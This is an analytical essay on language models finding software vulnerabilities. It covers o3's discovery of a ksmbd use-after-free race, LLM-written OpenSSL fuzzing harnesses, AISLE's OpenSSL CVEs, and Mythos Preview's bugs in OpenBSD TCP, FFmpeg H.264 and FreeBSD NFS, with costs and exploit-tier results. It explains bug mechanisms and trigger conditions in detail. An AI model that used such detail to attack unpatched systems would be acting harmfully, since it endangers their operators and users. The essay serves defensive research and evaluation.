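When a client logs in again on a session that is already valid, the server frees the old user record and calls a function that normally stores a new one. If that function fails before storing the new record, the session setup handler reads `sess->user`, which still points to the freed record, while handling the failure. The programmer apparently assumed that the function would always replace the record, or that nothing would use the old one after a failure. Intruder, a security company that tracks CVEs, lists version 5.15, the first to include ksmbd, as the earliest affected kernel.

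Heelan thought this bug was a good test because it was neither trivial nor extremely hard to find. A model would have to work out how a session becomes valid, see that the login function can return without replacing the record, and find other code that still uses the record. But he could explain the whole code path to a colleague in ten minutes. He calculated that all the ksmbd functions between the arrival of a packet and the bug total about 3,300 lines.

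### One hundred runs on 3,300 lines

Heelan called o3 directly through its API, without a scaffold. The model answered from the text it was given and could not open other files, run the kernel or test a guess.

He wanted to choose the code by a rule that an automated system could follow. He started with the session setup handler and added the functions it calls, directly or through other functions, to a depth of three. He also included the code that receives a request, chooses its handler and closes the connection. Without that code, the model would have had to guess how the data structures had been created, which he expected would lead to more false reports. The total was about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

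In the prompt, Heelan asked for use-after-free bugs and briefly explained ksmbd's architecture and threat model. He also urged the model to report no bugs rather than false ones. He compared the prompt to saying a prayer, as he had not run enough tests to know whether this warning helped.

In 100 runs, o3 found the Kerberos bug 8 times and concluded 66 times that the code contained no bug. Heelan also counted 28 false positives, or about 3.5 for every correct report, even though he had asked o3 to be cautious. These numbers add up to 102, which he does not explain. The first two count runs and the third counts reports, so a few runs may have produced more than one report. He doesn't describe the false positives either, so they may include both behaviour that cannot occur and ordinary bugs.

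Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never found it. Heelan describes o3 as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7 on this test, but the counts are too small to support that ratio with much confidence. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between o3's 8 successes and Sonnet 3.7's 3 would still appear in about one comparison in five.

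### Twelve thousand lines and a new bug

Next, Heelan gave o3 the handlers for every SMB command at once. If that worked, a future tool could pass whole files to the model instead of assembling the code for each handler. The handlers are all in `smb2pdu.c`, a file of about 9,000 lines. With the surrounding connection code, the input came to about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens. He again ran the model 100 times.

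This time o3 found the Kerberos bug only once, a rate at which a searcher needs hundreds of runs rather than dozens. But while reading the other output, Heelan came across a report of a similar bug that he had not known about, in the logoff handler. It became CVE-2025-37899. The important lines were:

```c
ksmbd_conn_wait_idle(conn);
/* ... */
if (sess->user) {
    ksmbd_free_user(sess->user);
    sess->user = NULL;
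}
```

The first line makes the handler wait until the other requests on its own connection have finished. It does not wait for requests on a second connection bound to the same session. The bug therefore depends on the order in which two threads happen to run, which makes it a race condition:

| Step | Worker for connection 1 | Worker for connection 2, bound to the same session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Starts a request that uses the session |
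| 2 | Receives a logoff and waits for connection 1's other requests | Is still working |
| 3 | Frees the user record | Is still working |
| 4 | | Follows `sess->user` into freed memory |
| 5 | Sets `sess->user` to NULL, a value that means "no address" | |

If the second worker reads the pointer only after step 5, it may dereference NULL and crash the kernel instead of using freed memory. The report from o3 included both outcomes.

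o3 also identified the underlying mistake. When a worker begins a request, ksmbd raises the session's reference count, which tracks how many threads are using the session, so that it isn't freed too early. The user record had no such count. Jeon (2024) had added the session's count only in October 2024, while fixing another race between logoff and session setup. That race had been reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' finds on to software makers. Jeon also put a lock around the line that marks the session as expired, but left the lines just below the lock, which free `sess->user`, unchanged. So a maintainer repairing a race in this function had missed the one that o3 later described. Doyensec found that his fix also created a new use-after-free, CVE-2024-50283, in which the server released its reference to a session and then used the session again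 while preparing its reply.

Heelan puts the signal-to-noise ratio "in this case" at about 1 to 50, but he doesn't show how he calculated it or give a count of false reports for the larger input. He may have meant that each of the two bugs was correctly reported once in 100 runs, which is one correct report per 50 runs. There would then be fewer than 50 false reports per correct one, because some runs presumably reported nothing. Even so, a reader had far more to sift through than in the first experiment.

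Neither Heelan's post nor his patch includes a crash or a sanitizer report for the new bug. He judged o3's explanation by reading the code, and Jeon accepted the fix. The patch deletes the four lines that free the user record at logoff. It entered the kernel's code on 25 April 2025, about a month before Heelan published his post, but some older kernels went unfixed for much longer. Kalashnikov (2025) was still proposing the fix for one of them in late November.

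It is less clear how dangerous the bug was. Heelan calls it a remote vulnerability, but Rapid7 (2025) lists it with a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 and a "local" attack vector, which normally means that the attacker already has access to the machine. That label is odd for a flaw in a network server, and the Zero Day Initiative (2025) rated another race in ksmbd's session handling as a network attack, with a score of 8.5. However, binding a second connection is part of a feature called multichannel, which is off by default, so the sequence in the table seems to work only if an administrator has enabled both ksmbd and multichannel.

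### Why setting the pointer to NULL was not enough

Heelan had already submitted a fix for the Kerberos bug when he read o3's report. His first patch, from 15 April, set `sess->user` to NULL immediately after the server freed the record (Heelan, 2025). This is a common fix for a use-after-free, because NULL indicates that there is no user, and any code that runs later does not use the pointer.

It works if only one thread can use the pointer. With two, another worker can still follow the old address in the short interval between the free and the assignment. Reversing the two statements would not solve the problem either, because the other worker may have read the address before either one runs.

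The logoff handler already set the pointer to NULL after freeing the record. After reading o3's explanation of why the handler was still vulnerable, Heelan realized that his own patch for the Kerberos bug had the same weakness. He had used session binding to reach an earlier ksmbd bug but had not thought of it while fixing this one. When he went back through o3's reports on the Kerberos bug, he found the same inadequate fix in some and a warning in others that session binding made it inadequate.

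Heelan's second patch removes the early free. The server now stores a user record at the first successful login. If the client logs in again, the server compares the new user with the stored one, refuses the login if they differ, and discards the new record. The stored record stays in place, so another worker can keep using it. The flaw in the first patch has its own entry, OSV's *CVE-2025-37924* (2025).

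Heelan concluded that, in theory, he would have fixed the original bug better with o3 than without it. He said "in theory" because he doubted he would have read every report carefully enough to notice the better fix among so many false reports. The insight was useful to him only after the logoff report had shown him what to look for.

### How much the find depended on Heelan

A commenter on the post objected that language models don't reason or understand code, and found it unsurprising that the new bug was closely related to the one Heelan was using as a test. Heelan replied that he was not attributing human qualities to o3, and would just as readily say that a fuzzer had "solved" a problem. He found it more useful to think of a model as something like a fuzzer, which draws samples from a distribution. In his view, it doesn't matter if 99% of the answers are nonsense, as long as another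 mechanism can check them.

Both bugs are use-after-frees of the same field in the same file. But by Heelan's account of the prompt, he did not tell o3 about the Kerberos bug, so the model was not extending an example he had supplied. The similarity more likely came from his request for one class of bug and his choice of code, much of which handles sessions. This guidance was looser than what Big Sleep received in its variant analysis.

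The similarity probably helped Heelan more than it helped the model. He had just studied how ksmbd creates and frees `sess->user`, and he knew from experience that two connections could share a session, so he could recognise one correct report among many wrong ones. A maintainer with less recent knowledge of that code would have needed longer for each report and might have dismissed this one. In his reply to the commenter, Heelan assumes there is a mechanism for checking answers, but in this experiment he checked them himself.

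Heelan also used his knowledge of the bug to choose the code. He stopped at a call depth of three because that was just enough to include everything needed to understand the bug. A search for unknown bugs can't set its limit this way. The model may miss a bug if it is given too little code to recognize it, and the fall from 8 finds to 1 suggests that it will often overlook the bug if given too much. In this respect, the second experiment is better evidence, because Heelan did not tailor the larger input to the bug that was found in it. But he still chose one small part of a very large kernel, and he had already found several bugs in that part.

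### How well fuzzers had covered ksmbd

People began to fuzz ksmbd before it was in the kernel. In *ksmbd testing progress* (April 2021), Jeon welcomed a small, unfinished fuzzing project by another developer, Aurélien Aptel. The code joined the kernel a few months later, and researchers kept finding serious flaws in it. In *Abusing Linux In-Kernel SMB Server to Gain Kernel Remote Code Execution* (2023), Teissier and Minster still called it a "young component" and combined several of its vulnerabilities into a demonstration attack.

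By the following year, Jeon could report that he had added ksmbd to syzbot, the kernel's automated fuzzing service, and tested it with his own fuzzing tool, and that reports from outside had fallen significantly. But syzkaller, the fuzzer behind syzbot, was poorly equipped for ksmbd. It generates system calls, whereas a client reaches ksmbd by sending network messages in the right order. It also needs coverage feedback, and ksmbd does most of its work in worker threads. In August 2025, Kim, in *[PATCH] ksmbd* (2025), explained that the kernel was losing the coverage data from those threads and proposed a way to collect it. Kim added that syzkaller still needed descriptions of ksmbd's requests, which were then in development. So when the Kerberos and logoff bugs came to light that spring, the standard fuzzer could not properly generate ksmbd's input or track which code that input ran.

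Doyensec did much better with a custom setup. Its researchers extended syzkaller with a function that sends SMB messages, and they wrote a grammar for the messages based on Microsoft's specification. Their harness read session and file identifiers from the server's replies to use in later requests. They also altered ksmbd to skip its password check. In their first round, syzkaller triggered two use-after-frees in session handling but could not produce an input that reliably reproduced either, so the researchers had to work out the causes from crash logs.

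In the second round, described in Doyensec's *ksmbd* (2025), the researchers enabled more features, including multichannel. After several weeks, the fuzzer had stopped reaching new code. They then gave it recorded network traffic as a new corpus, and it immediately found another use-after-free. According to Jeon, who fixed it, the bug occurs when a second channel sets up a session through the first channel's connection. So a fuzzer could find bugs very similar to the one o3 reported.

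Doyensec found 23 bugs over the whole project, most of them use-after-frees or reads and writes outside a block of memory. In one, which resembled the SQLite bug, a client could set a count to zero, and the server then read entry -1 of an array. KASAN, the kernel's memory sanitizer, missed the read because it landed inside the same block of memory as the array. A different sanitizer, which checks the declared size of arrays, caught it.

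Doyensec's fuzzing covered about 60% of ksmbd's directory and 70% of `smb2pdu.c`, the file with both of the bugs in Heelan's experiment. But Doyensec left out Kerberos because its multi-step login was impractical to fuzz, so more computing time would not have exposed the Kerberos bug. A harness that could complete a Kerberos login might well have found it.

Doyensec's failure to find the logoff bug is harder to explain away. Its researchers found fuzzing more stable with a single process, and worried at first that this would hide race conditions. They concluded that it had not made them miss any use-after-free, because syzkaller still ran some requests in parallel. That conclusion is too confident, since the logoff bug was in the kernel during much of their work and is not among the 23 bugs they found. To trigger it, a fuzzer has to bind two connections to one session and send a logoff on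 one while the kernel is still handling a request on the other. Parallel requests on a single connection would not be enough, because the logoff handler waits for those to finish. Code coverage also gives the fuzzer little guidance, since the handler runs the same lines whether or not another worker is using the record.

ksmbd was therefore not comparable to SQLite as a target. It had been in the kernel for about three and a half years, its fuzzing had serious gaps, and ordinary methods were still finding many bugs. They continued to do so afterwards. In April 2026, the developers of another custom fuzzer reported memory leaks in *[BUG] Linux Kernel ksmbd Multiple Memory Leaks in Session Handling*. Three months later, Montgomery, in *[PATCH] ksmbd*, used static analysis to find that one login method ended a user's previous session before it had checked the new login. The Kerberos code already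 did this in the right order. An AI assistant, Claude Code, suggested parts of the patch. For the larger question of what AI finds after heavy fuzzing, o3's bug is modest evidence. It is stronger evidence that by early 2025 a model could follow an object's lifetime across two threads, at least occasionally.

### Reruns and later experiments

In August 2025, a developer who goes by noperator repeated the test with OpenAI's newer GPT-5 and a tool called Slice. *slice* describes a search that covers ksmbd's whole directory, about 26,400 lines, but gives the models only small pieces of it. The search starts with CodeQL, a static analysis tool for querying source code somewhat like a database. A deliberately broad query found 1,722 pairs of places in the code, one where an object might be freed and one where it might then be used. Slice reduced these to 217 by keeping only pairs connected by a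 short enough chain of function calls. The smaller GPT-5 mini judged each pair and kept about nine, which GPT-5 then examined in more depth.

Slice found the Kerberos bug in all 10 runs, at an average cost of $3.35 per run. In one run it also reported a second possible bug, which noperator had not yet checked. Slice made almost no false reports, whereas o3 had made 28.

Slice's 100% hit rate can't be compared directly with the 8% in Heelan's runs, because each run of Slice makes more than 200 calls to a model, whereas each of Heelan's made one. CodeQL also narrows the search by giving the model a specific free and later use to consider. And noperator already knew about the bug. CodeQL's standard queries had missed it, so noperator wrote a broader one and checked that its results included the two functions involved.

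Slice also failed to report the logoff bug, which was almost certainly still in the code it searched, because that code lacked Heelan's first Kerberos patch, which came ten days before the logoff fix. Slice's filters probably explain the miss. They look for a chain of calls between the free and the use, and use GPT-5 mini to check whether the program can get from one to the other. In the logoff bug, the free and the use happen in separate threads, so there may be no such chain. The filters made Slice reliable on the known bug, but they would tend to discard bugs of this kind.

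Heelan later moved on to agents that can run programs and test their ideas. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, from January 2026, mentions that his bug-finding agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had discovered a previously unknown vulnerability in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. He now believed that using more tokens could produce more results in both vulnerability discovery and exploit development. In his exploit experiments, he reached the limit of his budget before the limit of the models' abilities. This is consistent with the ksmbd result, where a longer input made o3 worse, because the later work used the extra tokens for more searching and testing, not for more code in a single prompt.

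Heelan cautioned that QuickJS has at most a tenth as much code as the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, and is much less complex. He argued that contests, artificial examples and old bugs provide little evidence of what models can do against difficult software. He asked AI companies to use very large numbers of tokens on real targets such as the Linux kernel and Firefox, and to publish how many tokens they used and how many working exploits they got, even if they got none.

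## OpenSSL: fuzzing harnesses written by a model, and bugs found by reading

OpenSSL is a much harder target than ksmbd. Much of the internet relies on this library to encrypt connections and check the certificates that identify websites. Fuzzers had tested it for years before two groups used AI to find new vulnerabilities in it. Google had a language model write new harnesses for an ordinary fuzzer, and AISLE, a security company, built a system that analyses source code. OpenSSL publishes advisories that give each vulnerability's cause, severity and reporter, so outsiders can check much of what both groups claim.

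### How a model writes a harness

To write a harness by hand, a programmer has to know which function to call, how to construct its arguments and what to clean up afterwards. Google (2024) describes a system that hands most of this work to a model:

1. The system picks a function, ideally one that the existing harnesses barely reach.
2. It gives the model the function's definition, the data types involved, code that calls the function and any existing unit tests, and asks for a harness.
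3. It compiles the harness and sends any error messages back to the model to fix.
4. It runs the harness briefly, and the model corrects obvious mistakes.
5. It runs the corrected harness for longer, and the model examines each crash to work out the cause.

In August 2023, Google's system could only draft and compile harnesses. By November 2024 it handled the later steps too, and had added more than 370,000 lines of coverage across 272 projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The new harnesses exposed 26 vulnerabilities in projects that already had hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. One was in a cJSON function that already had a human-written harness, so a different harness can find new bugs even in code that fuzzers already reach.

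All 26 vulnerabilities were found with harnesses written by code-bison, according to SC Media. Code-bison is an older model than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Big Sleep used. It only had to write a program that called the right function in a sensible way, not recognise a vulnerability. In its account, Google doesn't report how many harnesses failed or how many crashes came from faulty harnesses.

### CVE-2024-9143

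One of the 26 was in OpenSSL's code for elliptic curves, which many encryption systems use. For one family of curves, the code calculates with polynomials whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. After each multiplication, it shortens the result using a fixed "field polynomial", which it stores as a list of exponents, largest first. For example, it stores x⁴ + x + 1 as 4, 1, 0. Simplified, the code goes through the list like this:

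```c
for (k = 1; p[k] != 0; k++)
    reduce(number, p[0] - p[k]);
```

The loop stops at exponent 0, the exponent of the constant term "+ 1". Every valid field polynomial has this term, because otherwise it would be divisible by x. But if a caller supplies x⁴ + x, the list contains no 0. The loop then runs past the end of the list and treats the memory there as more exponents, which determine where it reads and writes next.

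OpenSSL (2024) rated the bug Low and did not make a special release to fix it. In every protocol that its developers knew of, the other party either chooses from a list of named curves or sends the polynomial in a format that can't leave out the constant term, so hardly any real program was exposed. Because certificates use that format, a harness that fed certificates to OpenSSL could never have triggered the bug. This supports Google's claim that the existing harnesses could not have found it.

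Google thought the bug had probably existed for two decades. The oldest version that OpenSSL's advisory lists as vulnerable, 1.0.2, dates from 2015, which confirms about half of that period.

### Checking AISLE's count

AISLE, which has since reported bugs in curl too, began searching OpenSSL in August 2025. In September, OpenSSL (2025) announced three vulnerabilities, all reported by AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort. The next advisory, Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [27th January 2026]*, covered twelve more, with one rated High severity, one Moderate and ten Low. It credits AISLE's researchers with all twelve, though someone at another company independently reported one a month after AISLE did.

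The company also claimed credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs assigned in 2025, in a post quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026). This is correct, since ten of the January vulnerabilities and the three from September have 2025 numbers. The one that AISLE did not find, listed in OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5*, affected only a command-line tool. However, the count excludes CVE-2024-12797, a high-severity vulnerability that OpenSSL announced in February 2025, because its number is from 2024.

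AISLE says some of the January bugs date back to 1998. The advisories don't cover versions that old, so they can't be used to check this. Seven of the twelve bugs affect version 1.1.1, from 2018, and three of these also affect 1.0.2. The other five affect only version 3.0, from 2021, or later versions. One of the September bugs was less than a year old when Fort reported it. AISLE therefore found both bugs that had survived years of testing and bugs in fairly new code.

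### An overflow before any password or key

The high-severity vulnerability in January, CVE-2025-15467, was in OpenSSL's handling of CMS, a format for signed and encrypted messages such as secure email. Some encryption methods need an initialization vector, a value that makes each encryption different, and the message carries this value. OpenSSL copied the vector into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it would fit, so an attacker could send one that was too long and overwrite the memory after the block. The attacker needed no key, because OpenSSL copied the vector before checking that the message was authentic. The overwrite could crash the program or possibly let the attacker run code on the machine.

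Fuzzers usually find simple mistakes like this easily, and AddressSanitizer would have caught the write. Neither OpenSSL nor AISLE explains why years of fuzzing missed it. The most likely reason is that OpenSSL's CMS harness decodes a message, encodes it again and prints it, but doesn't try to decrypt it. The faulty copy happens when OpenSSL prepares for decryption. If this is right, adding one function call to the harness might have exposed the most serious bug in the January release.

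### Bytes left unencrypted

CVE-2025-69418 is a different sort of bug because it causes no crash. It affects OCB, an encryption method that processes a message in 16-byte blocks and produces a tag that reveals tampering. A 20-byte message, for example, has one full block and four bytes left over. On processors with built-in support for encryption, OpenSSL's low-level function encrypted the full block but didn't advance its position in the message, so it then processed the first four bytes again instead of the last four. The last four bytes could stay readable, and the tag didn't cover them, so an attacker could change them without detection.

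All of these reads and writes stay inside the message's own memory, so a sanitizer has nothing to report, and a fuzzer could have run the function millions of times without detecting the error. To catch it, someone would have had to test messages whose length isn't a multiple of 16 and compare the output with that of a correct implementation. OpenSSL rated the bug Low because most programs use its higher-level functions, which happen to avoid the problem by handling the full blocks and the remainder in separate calls. The bug affects versions back to 1.1.1.

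Among AISLE's first 15 finds, three others also involve no memory error: a timing difference that might reveal a private key, a tool that signed only the first 16 megabytes of a file, and a way to make OpenSSL reserve too much memory. The remaining 11 involve bad pointers or access outside a block of memory, and a fuzzer could in principle have found them with the right harness and enough time. Most of AISLE's finds are therefore evidence of gaps in what the harnesses exercised, and only a few are bugs that crash-based fuzzing can't detect.

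### What AISLE has not published

OpenSSL's advisories confirm that the bugs were real and record who reported them and when. Tomas Mraz, the OpenSSL Foundation's chief technical officer, praised the "high quality of the reports" in a statement that AISLE published. AISLE says its fixes went into OpenSSL for 5 of the 12 bugs from January, which matches the credits in OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*.

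The advisories don't confirm how AISLE found the bugs. They credit named researchers, whereas AISLE credits an "autonomous analyzer". The company doesn't explain which models the analyzer uses, how it selects code to analyze or whether it runs the code to confirm suspected bugs. AISLE's reports included steps to reproduce each bug, so either the system or a person presumably ran the code. AISLE also mentions six other problems, without CVEs, that OpenSSL fixed before they reached a release.

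AISLE has not published how many runs it made, what they cost, how many reports it discarded, or how many hours its researchers spent checking and improving the rest. It also doesn't say how many reports OpenSSL rejected. Its hit rate and confirmation rate are therefore unknown. The same 15 CVEs could have come from a system that found the bugs unaided or from one that produced thousands of guesses for experts to sort through.

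This also makes it hard to compare AISLE's approach with Google's. AISLE has far more OpenSSL CVEs, and more serious ones. But it started about two years later, probably with better models, and concentrated on OpenSSL while Google spread its effort over hundreds of projects. Neither has published what it spent on OpenSSL.

### Many more finders in 2026

Fort (2025) pointed out in *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025* that, by late October 2025, OpenSSL had announced only four vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers. Far more followed in 2026, and AISLE's share soon fell.

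| Advisory | CVEs | High | Moderate | Low | AISLE credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2026 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 13 March 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 April 2026 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 9 June 2026 | 18 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| 13 August 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 August 2026 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, Fort counts all five April bugs as AISLE's discoveries. This is somewhat generous because, according to the dates in the advisory (OpenSSL, 2026), others had reported two of the five before AISLE did. For one of these, AISLE was the last of six to report it. Another of the five was in hand-written assembly code, where AddressSanitizer can't help because the compiler doesn't insert its checks there. Alex Gaynor, a researcher at Anthropic, found the same bug two months later.

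Gaynor's name appears on seven of the 18 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL (2026) announced in June. None of the seven is a memory error, and fuzzing with a sanitizer would not have flagged any of them. In one, a typing mistake put the wrong certificate into a chain, so OpenSSL would accept almost any replacement for a trusted root certificate from someone who already had certain credentials. In another, a function for OCB encryption ignored the initialization vector, so every message under the same key used the same vector. The advisory gives Gaynor's employer but not his method, so it isn't clear how much of the work a model did.

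Thai Duong of the security firm Calif.io found June's High-severity vulnerability "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research", according to the credit. When OpenSSL checked a signed message with a certain empty field, it could free an object that belonged to the calling program, which would then use or free that object again. This use-after-free affects every version back to 1.0.2, and an attacker might be able to use it to run code.

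In January, AISLE had reported a minor flaw in the same kind of signature check, but not this one. In September 2025, it had also fixed an out-of-bounds error in the code that unwraps password-protected keys. Two other researchers independently reported another, equally old out-of-bounds read in that code in May 2026. So an area where AISLE's system had already found a bug could still contain others, some of them worse.

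In August, the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, was credited with the single bug in OpenSSL (2026) and two of the nine in Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*. Four of those nine were reported independently more than once, often within a few weeks. Most of the credits don't mention tools, but so many duplicates suggest that many people were now searching the same code in similar ways.

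OpenSSL fixed 14 vulnerabilities at the end of September (窓の杜, *「OpenSSL」に14件のセキュリティ欠陥、修正版が公開。「OpenSSL 3.0」はサポート終了*, 2026). The one rated High could leak an application's memory or crash the application (Lojo, *OpenSSL Fixes DTLS Memory Leak*, 2026). On 1 December, OpenSSL fixed another 16, three rated Moderate and 13 Low (Linuxiac, *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026). These releases and the advisories in the table bring the total for 2026 to at least 78, of which three were rated High.

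The total depends partly on how OpenSSL classifies reports. A post on the oss-sec mailing list describes a way to make a server use more and more memory. OpenSSL fixed this as a "bug or hardening" matter without a CVE, although it has given CVEs to other problems of excessive memory use. Severity ratings can also differ. OpenSSL (2026) rated the March vulnerability Low, but a developer discussing that advisory noted that several security scanners classed it as High because of its score in the US vulnerability database.

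New code accounts for some of the increase. OpenSSL added QUIC, a newer protocol for internet connections, in version 3.2, and bugs in it appear in the January, June, August and December releases. Five of December's 13 Low-severity vulnerabilities were in QUIC. One of that month's most serious problems was in Encrypted Client Hello, a recent feature that hides which website a user is visiting. A flaw in checking the server's name might let an attacker impersonate the server.

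## OpenBSD and FFmpeg: old bugs found by Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too capable at hacking for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and open-source developers access to the model so that they could repair important software before similar models became common. Carlini and colleagues supported the decision by citing bugs that the model had found in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD, the oldest of which was 27 years old. They also published how they ran the searches and what two of them cost, which AISLE has not done for OpenSSL.

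### The search

Anthropic's researchers used the scaffold described earlier. Mythos Preview ranked each program's files from 1 to 5, giving a 1 to files that only define constants and a 5 to files that parse raw data from the internet or check users' logins. Separate agents, each given a one-paragraph request, then searched the files in an isolated container, starting with the highest-ranked. The last agent, which judged the reports, also discarded reports of bugs that were real but would affect almost nobody. Professional triagers checked the most serious reports by hand before Anthropic sent them to maintainers.

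Heelan had chosen the code that o3 read, whereas Mythos Preview decided which files to search first. Almost all the finds needed no human help after the initial request, but people had done setup work beforehand. Carlini wrote the scaffold himself and built a FreeBSD environment for it, according to an email reported in flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026).

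### An impossible condition in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security, and many firewalls and routers run it. The bug was in its code for TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses to make sure data arrives complete. TCP numbers every byte, and the receiver acknowledges the bytes it has received. An extension called selective acknowledgement, which OpenBSD added in 1998, lets the receiver also report data that arrived after a gap. If bytes 1–10 and 15–20 have arrived, the sender records one "hole", bytes 11–14, and resends only those.

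When a new acknowledgement arrives, the sender's kernel goes through its list of holes and deletes any that the acknowledged range covers. If the range begins beyond the highest byte acknowledged so far, there is a new gap in between, so the kernel attaches a new hole to the end of the list. If the same range covered the only hole in the list and also caused the kernel to add a new one, the kernel would have nothing to attach the new hole to, so it would write through a NULL pointer and crash.

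No range should be able to do both. In the example, a range would have to begin at or before byte 11 to cover the hole and after byte 20 to open a new gap.

Two mistakes made this possible. The kernel checked that the end of the range lay within the data it had sent, but didn't check the start. It also compared byte numbers in a way that works only when they are fairly close together. These 32-bit numbers start again at zero after about 4.3 billion, and the kernel determines which of two comes first by going the shorter way round. On a clock face, this rule puts 8 both before 1 and after 3, because the shorter way is five hours in each case. Genuine byte numbers in a connection are never that far apart. But an attacker could send a range that started about halfway round from the real data, and the kernel would then place it both before the hole and after the highest acknowledged byte.

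An attacker could use the bug to repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over TCP. Carlini and colleagues don't suggest that it could do more than that.

Coverage feedback would give a fuzzer little help in finding this bug. Normal traffic makes the kernel delete holes and attach new ones, so both pieces of code look well tested, but only a small share of the possible start values triggers both at once. The `padding` value 4312 in the earlier five-line example is hard to find for a similar reason. However, Carlini and colleagues don't say how much fuzzing this code had received. The bug's age is therefore better evidence of what human auditors missed, in a project famous for its audits, than of what fuzzers missed.

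### Slice 65,535 in FFmpeg

FFmpeg is a better test of fuzzing. Nearly every major service that handles video relies on it, and researchers have written papers on how to fuzz media libraries like it.

The bug was in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a very common video format. H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. After decoding a block, FFmpeg smooths the edges between it and its neighbours, and it sometimes has to check whether a neighbour belongs to the same slice. To do this, it keeps a table with the slice number of every block position in the frame. Before decoding, it fills the table with the sentinel value -1, which means that the position has not yet been assigned to a slice.

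The table's entries have only 16 bits, and in that space -1 is stored as 65,535. The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit:

| Slice number | Table entry where there is no neighbour | FFmpeg's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,535 | Different slice, so leave the neighbour alone |
| 12 | 65,535 | Different slice, so leave the neighbour alone |
| 65,535 | 65,535 | Same slice, so the neighbour exists |

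Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame. In a frame constructed with 65,536 slices, the last is numbered 65,535, which matches the sentinel. When FFmpeg processes a block of that slice at the edge of the frame, it treats the missing neighbour as real and writes outside the block of memory. SQLite's `generate_series` bug also involved a sentinel of -1, but there the programmer had forgotten that the field could contain the sentinel, whereas in FFmpeg the programmer had not expected real data to reach the same value.

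The mismatch dates from 2003, when FFmpeg first supported H.264, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Anthropic says that automated tools had executed the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. This is plausible because the sixty-thousandth slice in a frame runs the same code as the third, so adding slices brings no new coverage to guide a fuzzer towards the harmful frame. A file with so many slices would also be fairly large, and many fuzzers limit the size of their inputs.

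Carlini and colleagues don't consider the bug critical. It lets an attacker write only a few bytes out of bounds, which the researchers thought would be hard to turn into a working attack. The search also found other vulnerabilities in FFmpeg's video decoders. The developers had fixed three of them in version 8.1 by the time of the announcement.

### A missing length check in FreeBSD

The FreeBSD bug, CVE-2026-4747, was much simpler and much more dangerous. It was in the kernel's server for NFS, a protocol for sharing files over a network. To check a client's identity, the server copied data from the client's message into a 128-byte block of memory. A header took up 32 of those bytes, which left 96 for the data. The server checked the data's length only against a general limit of 400 bytes, so a client could write up to 304 bytes past the end of the block. An attacker could use this to take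 full control of the server without logging in.

FreeBSD's developers released a fix on 25 March 2026, six days after Anthropic reported the bug, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src* (2026). The bug had been in FreeBSD for 17 years. It involves no unusual arithmetic, and AddressSanitizer's kernel counterpart would flag the write if a fuzzer sent a long enough message to that function. Carlini and colleagues conclude that a model can search every important file, including ones that people skip because they assume someone has already checked them. flyingpenguin, a blog critical of Anthropic, argues that MIT had fixed the same code in its own software in 2007. If so, a routine search for variants of that bug could have found the FreeBSD one years earlier.

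### What the searches cost

The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, or under $20 each on average. They produced several dozen findings besides the TCP bug, so each finding cost hundreds of dollars on average. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000. These sums don't include the wages of the people who checked the reports.

The run that found the 27-year-old TCP bug cost under $50, but finding the bug cost more than that because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. Each agent focused on one file, and most of the money went to files that didn't contain this bug, so a single run would almost certainly have missed it. Carlini and colleagues don't say how often an agent that started on the right file would find the bug, so it is unknown how many similar bugs the thousand runs missed.

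### Seven thousand entry points

The three showcase bugs were the best of a large collection, so they are weak evidence of how the model performs on average. A broader test used about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service. The researchers ran each model once at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters the code. They graded the worst crash from each run from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next.

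Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were already generally available, each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, and tier 3 in one. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5.

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many of the milder crashes as its predecessors. At the top of the scale, it had ten results and they had none. The test shows a bigger advance in exploiting bugs than in finding them. It also shows that the older models could crash continuously fuzzed software at a few hundred entry points, with one attempt at each. Some of these crashes may share a cause, and many may have no security consequences, but fuzzers had clearly missed many bugs that the models of early 2026 could find.

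Carlini and colleagues also claimed to have thousands more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. They reported that outside experts had reviewed 198 reports by hand and given the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, and a rating within one level of it in 98%. If the remaining findings showed the same agreement, they wrote, more than a thousand of them would be critical.

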